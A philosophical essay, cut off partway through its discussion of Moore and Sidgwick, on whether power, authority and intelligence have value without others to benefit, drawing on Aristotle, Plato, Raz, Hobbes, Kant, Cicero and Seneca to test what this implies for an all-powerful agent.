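# Whether power, authority and intelligence have value without others to benefit, and what follows for a dominant agent

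## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

The dependence claim is that power, authority and intelligence have value only if there are others for whom they matter. If it is true, a king's authority is worthless without a people, and so is unlimited intelligence in a mind alone in the universe. Versions of the claim appear in ancient ethics, theology and writing about tyrants. People usually care about it because they hope it shows that an agent stronger than everyone else would have a reason to keep the others around and treat them well.

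An early version of the claim appears in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle asks what use a ruler's prosperity is "without the opportunity of benefiting people". In Peters's translation, the man who seems to need friends most is the one who "has got power and authority". Aristotle was listing common opinions about friends in particular, and he did not go on to call the ruler's goods worthless. He also asked how anyone could protect such prosperity without friends, since the greater it is, the more it is at risk. That second question does not apply to an agent whom nobody can threaten, so only the question about benefiting people remains.

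Aristotle complicates that question later in the same book, where he holds that friendship ends when one party stands too far above the other. Gods are his clearest case, followed by princes. He therefore mentions a puzzle about whether anyone can wish a friend the greatest good of all, to become a god, since the wisher would then lose the friend. Aristotle says beneficence is exercised "chiefly", and at its best, toward friends, so an agent too exalted to have friends has lost the best outlet for what it can give, though it could still do good to strangers and subjects.

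### The argument in four steps

Getting from Aristotle's question to a conclusion about a supreme agent takes several moves, and they are easier to judge one at a time:

1. Power and intelligence are valuable only through the uses their holder makes of them.
2. Every worthwhile use of them needs others.
3. So without others, power and intelligence are worthless.
4. So an agent that dominates everyone has reason to keep others in existence and to benefit them.

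Authority does not appear in the list because directing others so plainly takes others. Power and intelligence are the harder cases.

Suppose a doctor has a cure for a disease that nobody, including the doctor, will ever catch. The cure seems worthless, and Aristotle gives the reason at the start of the *Ethics*. He says that the end of medicine is health, and that where an art has a product apart from the activity, the product is better than the activity. Without patients there is no product. Now suppose a mathematician has a proof that nobody else will read. It is a loss that nobody will check the proof or build on it, but the mathematician now understands what was obscure before, and it is hard to see why that should count for nothing. Aristotle himself allows that some ends are activities, and he later ranks contemplation as the activity that least needs company. The doctor fits both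 the premise that intelligence has value only through its use and the premise that every worthwhile use needs others, but the mathematician is a problem for one of them. If understanding is just intelligence at work, its value does not come from any further use. If understanding is itself a use of intelligence, it is a worthwhile one that needs nobody else.

A castaway who uses intelligence to stay warm and fed benefits from it, which raises a simpler worry about the premise that every worthwhile use needs others. A defender of the premise has to explain why benefits to oneself don't count.

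If both premises hold, power does seem to be worthless without others, provided "without others" means having none now and no prospect of any. Power is a capacity, and a capacity can have uses that its holder has not yet made of it. An agent that is alone but able to create others therefore still has a use for its power that involves others.

Even if power is worthless without other people, it is much less certain that its holder therefore has a reason to keep them. An umbrella is useless without rain, but its owner has no reason to wish for rain, and the doctor with an unused cure has no reason to spread the disease. Likewise, the holder of power has no reason to keep other people just to give the power a use, unless using it brings some good that the holder could not get otherwise.

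### Power, authority and intelligence

"Power" can mean power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, or power-over, the ability to make others do or suffer things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) collects the standard definitions of both. Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to some future apparent good, which is power-to. Max Weber and Robert Dahl defined power-over. For Weber, power is the probability that someone within a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A lone castaway who can light a fire has power in Hobbes's sense but not in Dahl's, which requires a second person.

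Theorists dispute how power-over and power-to relate. Some, including Steven Lukes in his later work, treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power-to. Hanna Pitkin thought that the word "power" has two different meanings. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival conceptions, one on which all social power reduces to power over others and one on which the core notion is power to effect outcomes. Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues instead that power-to also refers to social relations, so the two terms pick out the same category of social facts. That is plausible for the powers of ministers and employers, but less plausible for the power of the fire.

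Authority is the standing to give others reasons or duties by directing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of political authority separates several senses of the word: a justification for issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, the normative power to impose duties by issuing directives, and a right to rule that corresponds to those duties. The power to impose duties matters most for the dependence claim, because it is the sense of authority that brute strength most obviously fails to provide. A body can claim the right to rule and meet with enough acquiescence to govern without being legitimate, which the encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* calls "de facto authority". An invader with overwhelming force, or a supreme agent, may thus have complete power over a population and no authority in the sense defined here.

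Intelligence is the capacity to find things out and to choose effective means to ends. The premise about use fits the choice of means well, because means are almost by definition chosen for the sake of ends. But a mathematician can value finding things out for its own sake, so the premise fits that part of intelligence less well.

### Value as an end, value as a means, and value with a condition

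A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. Either kind of value is conditional if the thing has it only when some other condition holds. Philosophers long confused the distinction between final and instrumental value with the distinction between value a thing has in itself and value it gets from its relations to other things. Korsgaard separated the two distinctions in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, dating from 1983), and Langton (2007) opens with Korsgaard's complaint that missing the difference had left moral philosophy confused.

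The distinction allows for things that people value for their own sake, but only under certain conditions. Korsgaard's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) recounts, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. She suggests that it is good for its own sake in virtue of the role it plays in our lives, and writes that people value luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Power could likewise be valuable for its own sake, but only if there is someone it can benefit.

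This provides another way to support the dependence claim. The four-step argument relies on the premise that power and intelligence are mere means, which many philosophers will reject at once. William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes knowledge, understanding and power, along with honour and esteem. But if power is a final good on condition that others exist, the dependence claim still holds even though that premise is false.

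Whether a final good can have conditions of this kind depends on what one means by intrinsic goodness. Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), discusses the view that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it. On a strict view of intrinsic goodness, a state's intrinsic goodness can depend only on properties that involve no relation to other states, and the test is whether a universe containing only that state would be good. Pleasure's intrinsic goodness then cannot depend on the virtue that accompanies it. On a looser view, a state's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's goodness located in that state, whatever that share depends on, so the condition is allowed. Someone who thinks power is good in itself, but only if others exist, needs the looser view.

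Immanuel Kant also holds that the value of power and intelligence is conditional, but his condition is that their holder has a good will, whereas the dependence claim's is that there are others to benefit. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he counts intelligence among the talents of the mind and power among the gifts of fortune, and holds that each can become bad and mischievous unless the will that uses it is good. A good will, he adds, keeps its whole value even if it achieves nothing. Either condition can be met without the other. A cruel king with a million subjects has others to benefit but lacks a good will, while a well-meaning agent alone in the universe has a good will but no one to benefit.

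### Alone or on top, and worthless to whom

A lone agent exists in a world with no other minds. A dominant agent lives among others, none of whom can resist it. The first three steps of the argument are about the lone agent, and the last is about the dominant one. Because a dominant agent still has others around it, the argument doesn't show that its power is currently worthless. If the argument works, it gives the dominant agent a reason not to destroy everyone else, since that would make it a lone agent, and supposedly a reason to do them some good as well.

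"Worthless" can also mean several things. Power might be no good to its holder, no good to the world, or something its holder has no motive to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between the first two. If John is a villain, his health may be good for him, in the sense that it is in his interest, although it is not a good thing that he is healthy. A tyrant's power could be like John's health. The reverse is also possible, as when a ruler wears herself out in office and gets no good from power that benefits the world.

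The third reading concerns motives, which theorists of action standardly distinguish from normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves anyone. A motive is what in fact moves the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister and a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for her to introduce it, but if she is corrupt, her motive may instead be that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, a despot who has good reason to feed his people may do so purely from fear of revolt. If he loses that fear, he will stop feeding them, even though he still has good reason to continue.

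Each reading of "worthless" leads to a different conclusion about the dominant agent. If power without others is no good to its holder, any reason to keep others is self-interested and lasts only as long as the self-interest does. If such power is no good to the world, the reason applies even to an agent who would be perfectly content alone, though that agent may ignore it. If the claim is only that a lone agent would have no motive to use its power, no normative reason to keep others follows from that on its own, and an agent that has stopped wanting anything would not obviously want company.

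Philosophers also disagree about where normative reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple desire-based view, on which a fact is a reason for you to do something when it helps explain why doing it would achieve something you desire. On a simple value-based view, the fact must help explain why doing it would achieve something valuable. The desire-based view therefore gives a dominant agent reason to benefit others only if doing so would achieve something it desires. The value-based view requires no such desire, but it gives the agent reason to benefit others only if their good is worth achieving. That is a substantial assumption, and it does not depend on power being worthless without others.

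### What others could be needed for

The premise that every worthwhile use of power, authority or intelligence needs others does not specify what role those others play. They might be subjects who obey, beneficiaries whose lives go better because of what the agent does, witnesses who admire the agent, or rivals whom the agent can surpass. Readers often find the dependence claim persuasive because they assume whichever role makes the current example work.

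Only the role of beneficiary leads directly to step 4. Someone who needs subjects has a reason to keep them alive and obedient, but can do that through fear, without benefiting them. Aristotle observed that people in powerful positions tend to have two sets of friends, witty ones for amusement and clever ones to carry out instructions, and that they keep neither set for the friends' own good.

Witnesses are more demanding because they provide recognition, which is acknowledgement of one's standing by someone whose judgement counts. Applause on command is poor evidence of what the admirer thinks, so an agent that wants recognition may have some reason to leave its admirers free to withhold it. This constrains how it treats them, but falls well short of a reason to make their lives go well. Rivals fit a dominant agent worst of all. It can always outdo people who have no chance against it, but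 if it wanted a contest, its total dominance has already ruled one out. To get one, it would have to make others stronger, which it could have reason to do without having any reason to be kind to them.

The mathematician's missing readers could fill several of these roles at once. They might learn from the proof, admire it, or try to find a shorter one. The doctor's patients are mainly beneficiaries, which is partly why the dependence claim looks much stronger in the doctor's case.

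### What could support the argument

Conceptual analysis comes first, because if power or authority cannot exist without others, the question of their value to a lone agent is already settled. The analysis also bears on whether every exercise of intelligence requires others. In thought experiments about a lone agent, we remove everyone else and ask whether anything of value remains, which tests the two premises directly. Theology offers an unusual case, a God who lacks nothing and has no creatures until he makes them. The old question of why such a being would create anything tests the inference from worthlessness to a reason for action in a case where self-interest apparently plays no part.

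Accounts of tyrants and slave masters describe kinds of dominant agent that have existed. They bear on what rulers gain from subjects, admirers and beneficiaries, and therefore on whether a reason to keep people is also a reason to benefit them. Experiments can test whether people want power as a means or for itself, and whether effort still appeals to them when it achieves nothing. The results test the premise about use only if it is read as a claim about motives. Formal models, including models of AI agents, start from a stated goal and derive what an agent with that goal would do. They challenge step 4 by making explicit what the goal must include for the agent to have a reason to keep other people, let alone help them.

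## Whether power, authority and intelligence need others by definition

If something cannot exist in a world with only one mind, the question of its value there does not arise. Of power, authority and intelligence, only authority clearly cannot exist in such a world. A general alone on a desert island can issue orders, but they give nobody a reason or a duty to act. He cannot have authority over himself either, because anyone who can impose a duty on himself at will can also cancel it at will. He may keep his rank, in the sense that any soldiers who landed would have to obey him, but until they land he has no authority over anyone.

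### Authority and whom it serves

For authority to give its holder a reason for kindness, it would also have to exist for the sake of its subjects. Plato has Socrates argue something close to that in Book 1 of the *Republic*. His opponent, the teacher of rhetoric Thrasymachus, claims that justice is the interest of the stronger. He means the ruling power, which makes laws to suit itself whether the state is a tyranny, a democracy or an aristocracy. Socrates points out that rulers sometimes misjudge what suits them. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, strictly speaking, acting as a ruler, just as a doctor who makes a mistake is not acting as a doctor.

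Socrates then uses this strict way of speaking against Thrasymachus. A doctor in the strict sense heals the sick, and making money is a separate occupation even if most doctors also pursue it. Medicine aims at the good of the body it treats, and horsemanship at the good of the horse. Each art also commands the thing it works on. Ruling is an art too, so he concludes that a ruler in the strict sense aims at the good of the ruled.

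Thrasymachus answers that shepherds fatten their sheep for their own good or their masters', and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way. Socrates objects that Thrasymachus is no longer using "shepherd" in the strict sense. In that sense, a shepherd cares only for the flock, and if he thinks about eating the sheep, he does so as a diner. Socrates adds that people demand wages for ruling, which would be odd if ruling itself benefited the ruler.

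Socrates's reply about the diner saves his conclusion, but the conclusion then no longer rules out exploitation. Even if the art of shepherding aims only at healthy sheep, nothing in it forbids a shepherd from eating them later. The wages don't help much either, since a tyrant can take his pay directly from his subjects. Earlier in the same book, Socrates argued that the person best able to guard against a disease is also best able to give it to someone unnoticed. By the same reasoning, a ruler's knowledge of how to benefit his subjects would also help him exploit them.

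Thrasymachus and Socrates both compare rulers to shepherds, and agree that rulers need people to rule, but they disagree about what rulers need them for. So the fact that authority requires subjects doesn't settle whether it benefits them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more careful modern account, which he called the service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says the account addresses what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. For example, a skier crossing a glacier with a guide already has reasons to avoid the crevasses, to keep from dragging down the others on her rope, and to reach the hut before dark.

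Raz's dependence thesis holds that the guide should base his directions on reasons of that kind, which apply to her anyway, and not on his wish to ski past his brother's café. His normal justification thesis holds that the guide has legitimate authority to the extent that she is likelier to comply with her reasons by following him than by using her own judgement. If she would take a safe route 90% of the time by herself and 99% of the time by following him, he meets this condition. The preemption thesis holds that his direction is meant to replace her judgement about the route, so she should not treat it as one more consideration to weigh. If she overruled him every time they disagreed, she would always take the route she would have chosen by herself, and would be safe only 90% of the time.

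Kirby's *The Service Conception* also lists an independence condition, which restricts authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Excellent judgement about whom the skier should marry would not give the guide authority over her choice.

On this account, a dominant agent would have legitimate authority only over people who act better on their own reasons under its direction than without it. This condition is demanding, and meeting it depends on what the agent does for them.

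Even so, helping people to act on their reasons is different from benefiting them. If an avalanche buries a stranger, the guide may order the skier to dig all night, and he may be helping her do what she has most reason to do, even if she loses two toes to frostbite and only the stranger benefits. The account also doesn't give anyone a reason to want authority. A dominant agent that can get everything it wants by force may not care whether people have a duty to obey it.

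Critics also dispute whether good service is enough for legitimacy. Kirby finds it hard to tell whether Raz presupposes a further condition, that subjects reliably believe the authority meets the other conditions. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises a closely related requirement, that people be able to know the authority is legitimate. This requirement would matter a great deal for an agent far cleverer than its subjects, who might do better by obeying it but have no way to tell. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If legitimacy requires giving people a say, even a ruler that never made a mistake could lack authority over people it had never consulted.

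### Power with and without rivals

Power is harder to classify because Hobbes gave two accounts of it. In Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), he defined it as present means to some future good. Eleven years earlier, in *The Elements of Law*, he had written that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another".

The castaway's ability to light a fire doesn't count as power under the definition in the *Elements*, because there is nobody else whose power he could exceed. Hobbes cared about the excess because he thought people get in each other's way and equal powers cancel out. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, illustrates this with two people racing to grab an apple. The faster runner gets it, and the slower one's speed achieves nothing.

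But if there is only one runner, she can walk over and take the apple, since she needed to be fast only to beat rivals. She has no excess of speed over anyone, so she has no power by the definition in the *Elements*, yet she loses nothing that power would have brought her. The excess account therefore makes power depend on rivals by definition, but it doesn't make rivals any more valuable to have.

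Glory is the one exception. Hobbes defines it in the *Elements* as the feeling that comes from thinking our own power is greater than that of the person contending with us. Someone who wants glory needs a rival, but mainly in order to beat them.

Field also argues that in the *Elements*, "power" mostly means a person's own faculties of body and mind, and comparison with others only determines what those faculties can achieve. In *Leviathan*, she finds, all power depends on social relations, even though the definition there sounds more solitary than the one in the *Elements*. Hobbes's examples support her. He counts servants, friends and reputation as power. Riches count if their owner is generous, because generosity attracts friends and servants, whereas a miser's riches only attract envy. The sciences are only a "small power", because so few people can recognise them. Field's explanation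 is that in a world full of other people, using any ability requires them to help, or at least not to interfere. A scientist who understands nature perfectly can still do little if her neighbours keep wrecking her laboratory.

Field's point holds for people who live among other people, but it doesn't prove that power needs others, because nobody can wreck a castaway's laboratory. Much human power consists of what others are prepared to do. A king's guards obey him partly because each guard expects the rest to obey. Hobbes wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, that the power of the mighty rests only on what people believe. If the people disappeared, so would that king's power. An agent that relied on its own strength, or on machines that ran without anyone's cooperation, would keep most of its power if everyone else disappeared. This difference comes from how each gets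 things done, not from the definition of power.

*Leviathan* does contain one definition that makes a lone agent worthless. Hobbes says that a man's "worth" is his price, meaning what someone would give for the use of his power. An able commander is worth a great deal when war is coming and much less in peacetime, and "not the seller, but the buyer determines the Price". A lone agent has no buyers, so it has no price. Its power may still be useful to it, just as the castaway's fire keeps him warm even though it has no price. The dependence claim may be appealing partly because we easily confuse having no price with having no value.

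### Intelligence and the solitary thinker

People learn to speak, count and prove things from other people, so human intelligence needs others to develop but not to continue. A castaway living alone can still do arithmetic, but he can't teach, persuade or bargain, because those uses of intelligence require someone else. The question is whether any of the uses left to him are worthwhile.

Aristotle thought that intelligence keeps its best use even when no one else is there. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a just person who has the necessities of life still needs people to treat justly and people to act justly with. Brave and temperate people need others in a similar way. A wise person can contemplate alone, and the wiser he is, the better he can do it, though Aristotle allows that he might do it better with fellow workers. He also says that contemplation seems to be the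 only activity we love purely for its own sake, since it produces nothing beyond the contemplating.

He seems to use "contemplation" to mean thinking about what one already understands more than working it out, since he expects people who have knowledge to spend their time more pleasantly than people still looking for it. That makes contemplation suitable for an agent of unlimited intelligence, which might run out of things to discover but could still think about everything it had discovered.

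The argument is difficult to fit with Book 1, where Aristotle says that happiness must be self-sufficient, by which he means sufficient for a person together with parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, not for someone living a solitary life. In *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation*, Gasser-Wingate asks why it should count in favour of contemplation that we can do it without colleagues, if a life that lacks nothing doesn't lack colleagues. His answer is that Aristotle prizes activities whose success depends on us rather than on luck or outside help. On this reading, contemplation is the most secure of our good activities, but a human life containing nothing else could still lack a great deal. Gasser-Wingate also cites a remark in the *Politics* suggesting that only "a beast or a god" could be self-sufficient to the highest degree.

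Aristotle's gods are therefore closer to a lone or dominant agent than his philosopher is. In the next chapter he argues that none of the moral virtues suits a god. It would be absurd for gods to sign contracts and return deposits. Nor can they be generous, since, as he asks, "To whom will they give?" Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and active. The only activity left for them is contemplation, and Aristotle concludes that theirs is the most blessed life.

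In Book 8 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle asks what use a ruler's prosperity would be without the opportunity to benefit people. The gods of Book 10 have nobody to give to, yet he thinks they are better off than anyone. These views are consistent because prosperity and understanding are different goods. Money and high office are means of doing things, so it is fair to ask what use they are when there is nobody to do things for. Understanding is an activity people want for its own sake. Aristotle also says that external goods can get in the way of contemplation, and that people can act nobly without ruling land and sea. If he is right, a contemplative has little use for great power even when surrounded by other people.

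Perfectionists, who hold that developing our capacities is good in itself, reach a similar view of knowledge without relying on Aristotle's gods. They think knowledge makes a life better even if it pleases or helps no one, so a lone agent's understanding of the universe would be valuable. People who think that only how lives feel matters would have to say that understanding is worthless to a lone agent unless the agent enjoys it, but enjoyment doesn't require company either. Both views count against the premise that every worthwhile use of intelligence needs others.

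The ability to choose effective means is less independent of others than understanding is. Aristotle ties prudence, or practical wisdom, to the moral virtues, most of which concern how we treat each other. A lone agent can still plan how to stay warm. But if it has no needs or projects, it has no use for skill in choosing means, however well it understands the stars.

### Capacities that nobody uses

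Ordinary life seems full of counterexamples to the premise, accepted so far, that power and intelligence are valuable only through the uses their holder makes of them. A family that keeps a fire extinguisher in the kitchen for thirty years is right to have it, even if they never need to use it. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, relied on a similar premise to explain why God created the world.

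Hobbes thought power in general is like this. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he denies that happiness consists in "the repose of a mind satisfied", because we have no final aim that would end our wanting. People know that they will want things later, but not which things. Field points out that I might keep grain in case I want to farm, or a lawyer in case I end up in court, but that above all I will want something that serves almost any purpose. For people living in society, she argues, that is the allegiance of others. Hobbes likewise says that people pursue power restlessly because they cannot be sure of keeping what they need to live well unless they acquire more.

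Someone who accepts the premise about use can reply that the extinguisher is valuable because of the fire it might have put out. The premise then becomes that a capacity is worth what its possible uses are worth, weighted by their likelihood, which decision theorists can calculate. This version is more plausible but gives less support to the dependence claim. If a castaway stores firewood for a winter that turns out mild, the firewood was still worth having, even though no one else was involved.

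Security is a reason to want more power only up to a point. Hobbes's people need more of it because others can attack them and because they can go hungry. An agent that nothing can harm and that already has all it needs has neither reason. Much of its power would be surplus even if it lived among eight billion people, because the surplus comes from its safety rather than from being alone. If the agent cares about those people, it still has many uses for its power, because they can be hungry or in danger when it isn't. But it has to care about them first, and having surplus power doesn't make it care.

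Some options also seem valuable even when there is no chance that anyone will take them. Suppose a hermit and a prisoner in solitary confinement eat the same meals and read the same books. The hermit could walk down to the village, but he never will. Most of us would still rather be the hermit, because he lives as he does by choice. If turning the option down counts as using it, then almost any capacity is in use all the time, and the premise no longer shows that any capacity is worthless.

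The hermit can choose company, but an agent in an empty universe can do so only if it can create other minds. In this respect its solitude is more like the prisoner's, which gives it a reason to want others within reach. The hermit's case shows that this reason can be weak, since he has a village nearby and has never done anything for the people in it.

### A good will and conditional value

Kant makes the value of power and intelligence depend on their holder's good will, and he extends this condition even to self-control and calm deliberation. He says a villain's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. By the same reasoning, the presence of other people makes a cruel agent's power worse, because the agent then has someone to hurt.

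A lone agent can meet this condition, because a good will doesn't have to achieve anything. Kant says that a good will is more than a wish and summons every means in its power, but a lone agent can do that too. Kant counts preserving one's own life as a duty, and looking after one's own happiness as at least an indirect one. He also says that we have a duty to be beneficent when we can, but a lone agent has no one else to benefit, so it doesn't violate that duty.

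A dominant agent can be beneficent, and if Kant is right, it therefore has a duty to be. The four-step argument was also meant to establish that an agent stronger than everyone else should benefit the others, but for Kant the duty comes from what morality requires of any rational being with the means to help. The duty would hold even if power could be fully enjoyed alone.

Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why the reason for treating people well matters. The shopkeeper never overcharges inexperienced customers, because a reputation for fixed prices is good for business. His customers get honest treatment, but he acts from self-interest, so Kant thinks his honesty has no moral worth. A dominant agent that treated people well only to keep its own power worth having would be in the same position. The people under it would also have a more practical worry, that it might find another way to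 make its power worth having.

Conditional value is easy to mistake for instrumental value, and Korsgaard thinks the confusion has serious consequences. One is that people assume that if a thing is good only because it is pleasant, it must be merely a means to pleasure.

Similarly, even if power is good only when others exist, it need not be a means to their good. Conducting, for example, has no value without an orchestra, but that value is separate from the players' welfare. A conductor doesn't conduct for the sake of the violinists, and a tyrannical conductor can get a superb performance out of miserable players.

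Conditional value of this kind may still give an agent some reason to keep others in existence. An umbrella gives its owner no reason to wish for rain, because it is only a means of staying dry and he is already dry. But if power is good as an end whenever others exist, keeping them in existence keeps something good in the world. That would support half of the last step in the four-step argument, but not the other half, which is that the agent should benefit the people it keeps.

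The half that survives still depends on what the condition is. In "Two Distinctions in Goodness", Korsgaard contrasts Kant with G. E. Moore over whether some things are good as ends because people take an interest in them, and she challenges Moore's view. If someone's interest is what makes power good as an end, a lone agent can supply that interest by caring about its power for its own sake, as a collector cares about stamps that nobody else will ever see. The dependence claim would therefore need an explanation of why only other people's interest counts.

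## Thought experiments about an agent left alone

We can't tell from definitions alone whether power and intelligence are worth anything to a lone agent, so philosophers since Aristotle have tried to find out by imagining one. Most of them agree that being alone would be miserable, but that doesn't by itself show that the value of power and intelligence depends on having others to benefit.

### Turning down the world

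In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers whether happy people need friends. Some say they don't, because they already have every good thing. Aristotle replies that it would be strange to give a happy person every good except friends, whom people think the greatest of external goods. It would also be strange to make him solitary, because "no one would choose the whole world on condition of being alone". He explains that human beings are political creatures whose nature is to live with others.

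This offer takes everyone away at once, so it doesn't show whom we would miss. Aristotle's other arguments in the chapter are more specific. A good person needs people to benefit, which is why both the prosperous and the unfortunate need others. Staying active is hard alone and easier in company. We can also observe our neighbours' actions better than our own, so a happy person who enjoys good actions will want good friends whose actions he can watch. He has no need of friends who are merely useful, and little need of friends who are merely pleasant. He needs people to share discussion and thought with, which Aristotle contrasts with cattle feeding in the same place.

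Even if everyone would refuse Aristotle's offer, the world might still be worth a great deal to someone alone. A buyer who turns down a mansion because it is next to an airport still thinks the mansion has value, but not enough to put up with the noise. A fairer test would offer the world to someone who will be alone either way. A castaway with no hope of rescue would surely rather have a continent, with its orchards and libraries, than a sandbank.

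In *On Friendship*, Cicero describes a case closer to the castaway's. His speaker, the Roman statesman Laelius, imagines that a god carries someone off to a place where the god supplies everything his nature requires but never lets him see another human being. Laelius thinks nobody could bear such a life or enjoy any pleasure in it. Because the god provides the necessities, the person misses other people's company rather than their practical help.

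Laelius then repeats a remark that he heard at third hand and thinks came from Archytas of Tarentum, a Greek mathematician. According to the remark, a man who went up to heaven and saw clearly the order of the universe and the beauty of the stars would take little pleasure in the sight, though it would have delighted him if there had been someone to tell.

The traveller has no one to tell what he saw. A listener might learn something from him, but Laelius is concerned only with the traveller's own pleasure. Even if the traveller doesn't enjoy seeing the order of the universe, he understands something he didn't before. Earlier in the dialogue, Laelius asks whether prosperity doesn't lose half its value when there is no one to share the joy. The dependence claim is stronger, since it says that all the value is lost.

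Laelius also mentions Timon of Athens, who hated mankind but still needed someone to listen to his venom. His need for other people left them worse off.

Cicero uses another solitary man in *De Officiis* (*On Duties*) to argue that our duties to society come before the pursuit of knowledge. The man has plenty of everything and can study whatever is worth knowing in perfect peace. Cicero says he would die if he could never see another human being. The Latin is literally "he would depart from life", which could mean either that loneliness would kill him or that he would choose to die. Either way, he needs company to live, but this doesn't show that company makes his learning worth having, any more than his need for water shows that water does.

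Cicero also argues that the study of nature would be "lame and defective" if no practical results followed, and that even the most absorbed scholar would drop his research if he heard his country was in danger and he could help. The scholar's choice shows that his country's safety matters more than his research, but the research could still be worthwhile when everyone is safe. A surgeon who leaves a concert for an emergency can consistently think the concert was worth going to.

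Some people in Cicero's day thought that if necessities came free, the ablest people would give up everything else for study. Cicero answers that they would still want to escape loneliness and find someone to share their studies. Castellano (2012), in *Foundations of Ethics, Volume I*, objects that many scholars are content to work in isolation and value learning for its own sake. That is a good reply to a claim about what all gifted people want, although most such scholars own books by other people, and many hope for readers. On Castellano's interpretation, Cicero also thinks that a perfect hermit would have no use for moral wisdom, because he would have nobody to treat justly or generously. Castellano disagrees here too, because he thinks we have duties about our private thoughts and feelings.

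### Seneca's two answers

The Roman philosopher Seneca seems to accept the dependence claim in one letter to his friend Lucilius and reject it in another (both translated by Richard Gummere in *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*). In letter 6, Seneca says that he is glad to learn so that he can teach, and that he would refuse wisdom if he had to keep it hidden. He adds that "no good thing is pleasant to possess, without friends to share it."

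This condition takes away much less than Aristotle's does. Seneca would still have his friends and a city full of people. He couldn't teach them what he knew, but he could presumably still help them by acting wisely, just as a doctor can cure patients without explaining the treatment. He might also refuse for the sake of the friendship, even if he thought hidden wisdom was very valuable, because it is hard to be close to someone while hiding the most important thing in your life from him.

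In letter 7, Seneca imagines Lucilius asking why he learned so much if the crowd can't understand it, and replies that Lucilius learned it for himself. He also quotes with approval someone who put great effort into an art that would reach very few people, and who said he was content with few, with one, or with none at all.

In Letter 9, Seneca says that the wise man is self-sufficient but still wants friends. To explain how both can be true, he borrows a distinction from Chrysippus, an early head of the Stoic school, who said that the wise man is "in want of nothing" and yet needs many things. Needing something here means having a use for it, while being in want of it means being unable to live happily without it. A wise man needs his hands and eyes because he knows what to do with them, but if he lost them he would be satisfied with what was left. A fool needs nothing, because he doesn't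 know how to use anything, but he is in want of everything.

According to Seneca, the wise man therefore wants friends so that he can practise friendship and his noble qualities don't "lie dormant". He hopes for someone whose sickbed he can sit beside or whom he can free from captivity, not someone who will do the same for him.

If the wise man wanted friends only so that his noble qualities would not go unused, he would have some reason to hope that his friends fall ill and need his care. Seneca avoids this by adding that we seek friends as we seek a beautiful object, with no thought of gain, and that nature draws people to each other. But that attraction doesn't depend on having noble qualities or great power that would otherwise go unused, since someone with no talents at all could feel it.

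Seneca then asks what the wise man's life will be like if he has no friends, because he is in prison or stranded on a lonely shore. He answers that it will be like Jupiter's when the world dissolves, the gods merge together and nature rests for a while. Jupiter then withdraws into his own thoughts, rather as God might have done before creation.

Star (2023), in *It's Not the End of the World*, argues that Seneca appears to have added this quiet interval to Stoic physics, which otherwise went straight from the world's destruction to its rebirth. He points out that Jupiter is alone only briefly, whereas a prisoner or an exile doesn't know how long his solitude will last. This weakens Jupiter as an example of a lone agent, because he has a new world to look forward to.

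Star compares Seneca with the later Stoic Epictetus. Epictetus knew of people who imagined Zeus weeping at the end of the world because he had no Hera, Athena or Apollo. He thought they had misunderstood solitude, and said that Zeus is at peace with himself and thinks about the nature of his own government. If so, Zeus is content without company, but he is still thinking about governing, which involves others.

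Chrysippus's distinction makes Seneca's letter 9 consistent, because someone can prefer to have friends and still be happy without them. But it doesn't obviously reconcile letter 9 with letter 6. The Stoics thought a wise man's happiness comes entirely from within, so if Seneca refused wisdom that he had to keep hidden, he would be refusing the one thing that could make him happy in any circumstances.

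One way to reconcile the letters is to read letter 6 as being about what is pleasant to have, and letter 9 as being about what is enough for a happy life. Another is to read letter 6 as describing how a learner feels, since Seneca admits there that he still has faults to correct, and letter 9 as describing how a perfectly wise person would live. A supreme intelligence would presumably be more like the wise man of letter 9 than the Seneca of letter 6.

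Having a use for friends does little to protect them if one could happily do without them. Seneca compares the wise man to the sculptor Phidias, who could immediately carve another statue if he lost one. He also praises the philosopher Stilbo, who lost his wife and children when an enemy captured his city and then said that he had all his goods with him. Star asks whether such a detached response deprives both the survivor and the dead of their humanity. A dominant agent with Stilbo's outlook might enjoy having people around and not mind at all when they were gone.

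### Worlds with nobody to benefit

In the ancient cases, someone is left to enjoy what remains, or not. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore removed that person too. He was replying to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, who had written that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Sidgwick thought it reasonable to pursue beauty and knowledge only so far as they contribute to human happiness or to the perfection of human existence, and he went on to argue that happiness is what really counts. He observed that people honour science roughly in proportion to its usefulness, and that they tolerate apparently useless research partly because it sometimes turns out to be useful and partly because curiosity is an innocent pleasure.

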